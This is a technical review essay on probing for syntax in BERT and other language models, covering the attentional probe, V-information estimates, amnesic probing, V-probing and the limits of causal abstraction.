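The attentional probe could not extract most of the tree from the untrained network. This is probably the most important result in the paper, because measuring mutual information could not have revealed it. Mutual information is the same before and after training as long as different sentences get different vectors. The V-information of a head differs between the trained and untrained networks because K and Q can't undo the scrambling that a random network introduces.

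The contrast also partly answers the old worry that a probe learns the task by itself. The attentional probe had the same size and the same training sentences in both cases. If it could parse well from any vectors that identify the words, it should have done so on the untrained network too.

It is harder to tell whether the improvement comes from BERT's trained word vectors or its trained layers. An untrained network presumably has random word vectors and random layers, and random word vectors don't group nouns with nouns or verbs with verbs. A head might therefore do much better with BERT's trained word vectors alone, before any layer has combined information from the context. To separate the two effects, one could keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them, as Hewitt and Liang did with ELMo.

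### The other languages

In Basque, Turkish and Tamil, too, most of the estimated information was available to a head. The total was about 31 bits per sentence in Basque and Tamil but only about 15 in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues suspect the Turkish total is lower because the Turkish sentences were the shortest, averaging 10 words. Length is surely part of the reason, but Turkish also has the lowest figure per word, at about 1.5 bits, compared with 1.8 in Tamil, 2.1 in English and 2.4 in Basque. Turkish trees may be easier to guess from word positions alone, so that the representations add less information, or the parser may have learned less from the Turkish data.

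The Tamil result deserves the most caution. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues counted about 6,300 training words in the Tamil treebank, compared with some 204,000 in the English one. The attentional probe has roughly fifteen times as many trainable parameters as there are Tamil training words, and the parser that sets the ceiling is also short of data. A high percentage in Tamil could mean that a head can extract nearly all the information, or that the lack of data limited the probe and the parser to a similar degree.

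### How far to trust the percentages

Even in English, 31.2 bits is only an estimate of the mutual information, calculated as the difference between the losses of two trained parsers, one that sees only word positions and one that sees the representations. Each loss tends to be too high, because no trained parser is perfect. Excess loss in the first parser makes the estimate too high, and excess loss in the second makes it too low. The lower bound from 2020 avoided this problem by assuming the true entropy of the property was known. Counting tags gives a good estimate of that entropy for parts of speech, but there are far too many possible trees to count. The V-information figures are also differences between two losses, so neither 28.0 nor 31.2 bits is a strict bound.

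The losses measured without representations are probably less accurate than those measured with them. All of these probes score each link separately and multiply the scores. This hardly matters when there is little doubt about a sentence's tree, because high scores on the right links are enough. But a predictor given only the positions is uncertain about almost every link, and a product of separate scores can't fully express how the links depend on one another.

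Such errors would change the totals more than the shares. If both of the first losses were 5 bits too high, BERT's figures would fall to 23.0 and 26.2 bits, and its share would still be 88%. An error in the ceiling alone would change the share more. If a better parser raised the mutual information to 34.2 bits, the share would drop to 82%.

Comparisons between models are safer when they use the same probe and language. The loss without representations is then the same for both models and cancels out, so BERT's 2.5-bit lead over RoBERTa depends only on how well the trained heads predicted the trees from each model's vectors. The same is true of comparisons between layers and with the untrained network.

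## Do models use what their components could extract?

Pimentel and colleagues measured the 28.0 bits with a head they trained to parse. BERT learned its own heads by predicting missing words, so they did not have to compute anything like a dependency tree. The last experiment in the 2022 paper tests BERT's own heads.

### BERT's own heads as parsers

Pimentel and colleagues took the attention weights that each head of pretrained BERT computes and put them into the tree formula in place of the probe's. They evaluated the resulting trees by unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose predicted parent is correct. In all four languages, every head scored far below the trained probe.

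Earlier work had suggested the same conclusion. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reported that the best single head in BERT reached 34.5% UAS on English, while a simple rule linking neighbouring words reached 26.3%. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) paired each word with the word it attended to most, ignoring the direction of the link. Pimentel and colleagues describe its results as similar to theirs.

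The 2022 test is somewhat unfair to the real heads. Their weights don't include the artificial root, so every word gets the same root weight, and a head can indicate the main word of the sentence only indirectly. Choosing the wrong main word gives at least two words the wrong parent, which lowers the score by at least 13 points in a 15-word sentence. The test also puts the weights straight into the formula, which reads them in only one direction, so a head that always attended from verbs to their subjects would score badly. But the 2019 study that ignored direction got similar results, so direction is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

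Pimentel and colleagues suggest another explanation, that BERT may spread syntax over several heads. In "greed can blind love", one head might link subjects to verbs, another auxiliaries, and a third objects. Each would give a confident link for only one of the four words, but together they would find every link except the one to the root. *What Does BERT Look At?*, which Pimentel and colleagues cite as partial support, found heads that specialise in particular relations, although for many relations BERT's heads barely beat the simple rule.

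"The Architectural Bottleneck Principle" states that BERT has 8 heads, which looks like a mistake, because the base version used in the experiment has 12 heads in each layer (12 × 64 = 768). Its graphs show the heads of each layer ranked from 1 to 8, so the experiment may have left out a third of the heads, possibly including some good ones.

### Removing the information

A more direct way to test for use is to remove a property from the representations and see whether the network's behaviour gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors, deleted the direction the classifier relied on, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer predict the property. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. How well a probe could extract a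 property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested BERT on a task that requires grammatical number. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs to know whether the subject is singular or plural. Removing number from the vectors made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and for verbs. However, number is a much simpler property than a whole syntax tree.

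Results of this kind don't always carry over to other models. Tucker and colleagues (2021) erased information that a probe had identified and saw predictable changes in behaviour, but *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) notes that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

One could apply the same test to the attentional probe. Its K and Q matrices use at most 64 directions each, so a researcher could delete those 128 directions from the vectors entering a layer's attention and measure the effect on agreement. Deleting a sixth of BERT's 768 dimensions is enough to damage much besides syntax, so the researcher would have to compare the effect with that of deleting 128 random directions.

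### Keeping the trained weights

The ABP discards a component's trained weights, but a method called V-probing keeps those of the whole network. (The V stands for "variable" and has nothing to do with V-information.)

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) introduced V-probing for a model trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. The researchers froze the network, added the names of two quantities to the problem, and trained a linear classifier on the last vector to tell whether one quantity depends on the other. They also trained a small update to the input embeddings to adapt the network to the unfamiliar format. Most of the computation still has to happen in the frozen layers. When the text stopped before the question, the probe was at least 98.5% accurate, both for pairs with a dependency and for pairs without one.

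In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B models on logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. In 10 of 16 tests, the probe, applied before the model had written anything, was more accurate than the model's written answers. The models apparently held information that they did not use in their answers. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples for each task.

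Zhang and colleagues also ran the probe on a randomly initialised network and concluded that it did no better than guessing. Most of their figures support this, but on the multiple-choice version of a syllogism test the random network scored between 35% and 57%, when guessing would give 25%. Even these few trainable weights can therefore do part of a task by themselves. V-probing is closer to a test of use than the ABP is, but it measures what a network can do with an unusual input rather than what a particular head does with ordinary text.

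### Probe scores and grammatical performance

If models relied on the trees that probes find, we might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models' grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

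They used three probes: the structural probe, a variant of it with an orthogonal matrix, and a probe that predicts each word's parent from distances between vectors. None predicted overall performance. Differences in structural-probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in performance between models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

Only one grammatical phenomenon showed a significant link, the agreement of words like "herself" with the person they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues suspect this was a coincidence. They had also trained a control probe on word meaning rather than syntax, and it predicted performance on irregular word forms.

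On three of four difficult tests, they then compared, for each sentence, whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one from subject to verb, with whether the model preferred the right sentence. For most models the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would.

This study did not test the ABP, since all three probes measure distances with a single matrix, which makes them closer to the K = Q baseline than to the attentional probe, and the study made no interventions. The models' overall accuracies also ranged only from roughly 78% to 86%, which left little variation to predict. Still, the result gives no reason to treat what a probe can extract as a stand-in for what a model does.

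A probe can also score well on average but fail on the sentences where syntax matters. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural probe and the polar probe on BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters. They varied the distance between subject and verb by adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy on the link between subject and verb had already fallen by about 40 points. When another noun stood between them, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", more than half of the analyses were wrong.

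Pimentel and colleagues report averages over whole treebanks, where many links are short. The 3.2 bits that the attentional probe can't extract from BERT's best layer could be mostly about long or deeply nested links. Running the probe on the sentences of Diego-Simón and colleagues would show whether an attention head has the same weakness on these links as the single-matrix probes.

### One head or a whole layer

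A transformer layer runs many attention heads in parallel, but the attentional probe copies only one. Its score is roughly an upper bound on what a single head could extract, but it is closer to a lower bound for the whole layer, because a probe with twelve heads could always use just one of them.

The extra heads would lift a specific restriction. A head scores a pair of words as

r_iᵀ(KᵀQ)r_j

where KᵀQ has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, so the head can compare words in only 64 independent ways. The sum of twelve heads' scores can have the full rank of 768. It is then as flexible as the matrix W in the neural parser with no hidden layers. BERT doesn't add up its heads' scores like this, since each head applies its own softmax, but the sum gives an idea of what one head leaves out.

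For BERT in English, the other eleven heads would probably add little. They could add at most the missing 3.2 bits, unless the mutual information estimate is too low. Training probes with two, four and twelve heads would show how much the extra heads add.

One of the matrices that the probe leaves out is a head's value matrix V. The result a real head computes for word i is

Σ_j w_ij V r_j

(A further matrix then maps this result back to the size of the word's vector.) A head can pass on syntactic information through V even if its weights look nothing like a tree. Suppose an earlier layer has stored +1 in the vector of a plural subject, −1 in that of a singular subject and 0 in that of any other noun. In "the keys to the cabinet", a head that helps predict the form of the next verb could give each noun a weight of 0.5 and use V to copy the stored number. The result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 =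 0.5, which is positive, so the verb should be plural. The head has used the difference between the subject and the other noun, even though it gives both the same weight. Conversely, a head's weights can match the tree perfectly while its V passes on nothing useful.

Pimentel and colleagues asked only about computing attention weights, so the omission suits their question. Their figure is, if anything, too low as an estimate of everything a head could do with syntax. The omission is a bigger problem for the frozen-head experiment, because the head in the example uses syntax and would still fail as a parser.

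Adding V to the probe is difficult because the output would be one vector per word, and something else would have to extract a tree from those vectors. A head in the next layer is the natural candidate, but the probe would then copy two components, and the principle has no rule for when to stop adding more.

### Does the architecture settle how complex a probe may be?

The ABP bases the choice of probe on the network's own architecture rather than on the researcher's taste. But the attentional probe still fits about 98,000 weights to labelled trees, and Pimentel and colleagues report no control task, so there is no selectivity figure for it. A defender of the principle can reply that anything an attention head could memorise is part of what it could do. The probe's failure on the untrained network is also a partial answer to the objection.

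A control task would still be worth running. It would give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary rule for choosing its parent and measure how well a head learns these rules from BERT's vectors. If the head learned them almost as well as real syntax, much of the 28.0 bits could come from identifying words and memorising how they usually attach.

Pimentel later helped to show that the same problem affects causal abstraction, a method that intervenes on a network to test whether it carries out a given algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as one in which Kristi gives something to Juana and the model has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Researchers train an invertible map that turns a layer's vector into new coordinates, a few of which stand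 for this variable. They replace these with the values from another sentence, convert the vector back, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network counts as carrying out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, this test can match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
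- Different inputs have different vectors at every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In practice, even the last condition wasn't needed. With a flexible non-linear map, randomly initialised language models passed the names test with 100% accuracy, although they couldn't do the task at all. The 2020 argument about perfect probes also relied on every input having its own vector.

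Testing on new material gives some protection, since the map failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Linear maps also followed the model's actual ability more closely during training, though the researchers say they can't formally justify treating this as evidence for linear encoding.

Sutter and colleagues write that the probing literature never solved the problem of complexity, and their list of attempted solutions omits the ABP. They cite the 2022 paper as evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, but it is fairly weak evidence for this. An attention head reads each word linearly and multiplies only to compare words, yet it could recover 90% of the estimated information in BERT. The remaining 10% could be encoded non-linearly, or the head could have missed it just because it is limited to 64 dimensions.

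Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). Suppose a vector contains two numbers. One, d, is −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The other, s, makes the verb plural when positive and singular when negative. "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so s = −1 for both. Now choose the new coordinates

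u = d and v = s − 2d

For "the man", u = −1 and v = 1. Replacing u with +1, its value for "the woman", and converting back gives s = v + 2u = 3. The verb becomes plural because the map connected gender with number, but it looks as if the network used gender to decide number.

The researchers produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. The same kind of map found a more believable feature in Llama 3.1 8B, one that seemed to carry the one in two-digit addition. Swapping its value could make the model answer 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. (Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop isn't conclusive.)

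Swapping tests whether a direction can control the output, while deletion tests whether the network depends on it. A claim that BERT's heads use the syntax available to them would need evidence of both control and dependence, from sentences not used to train the probe.
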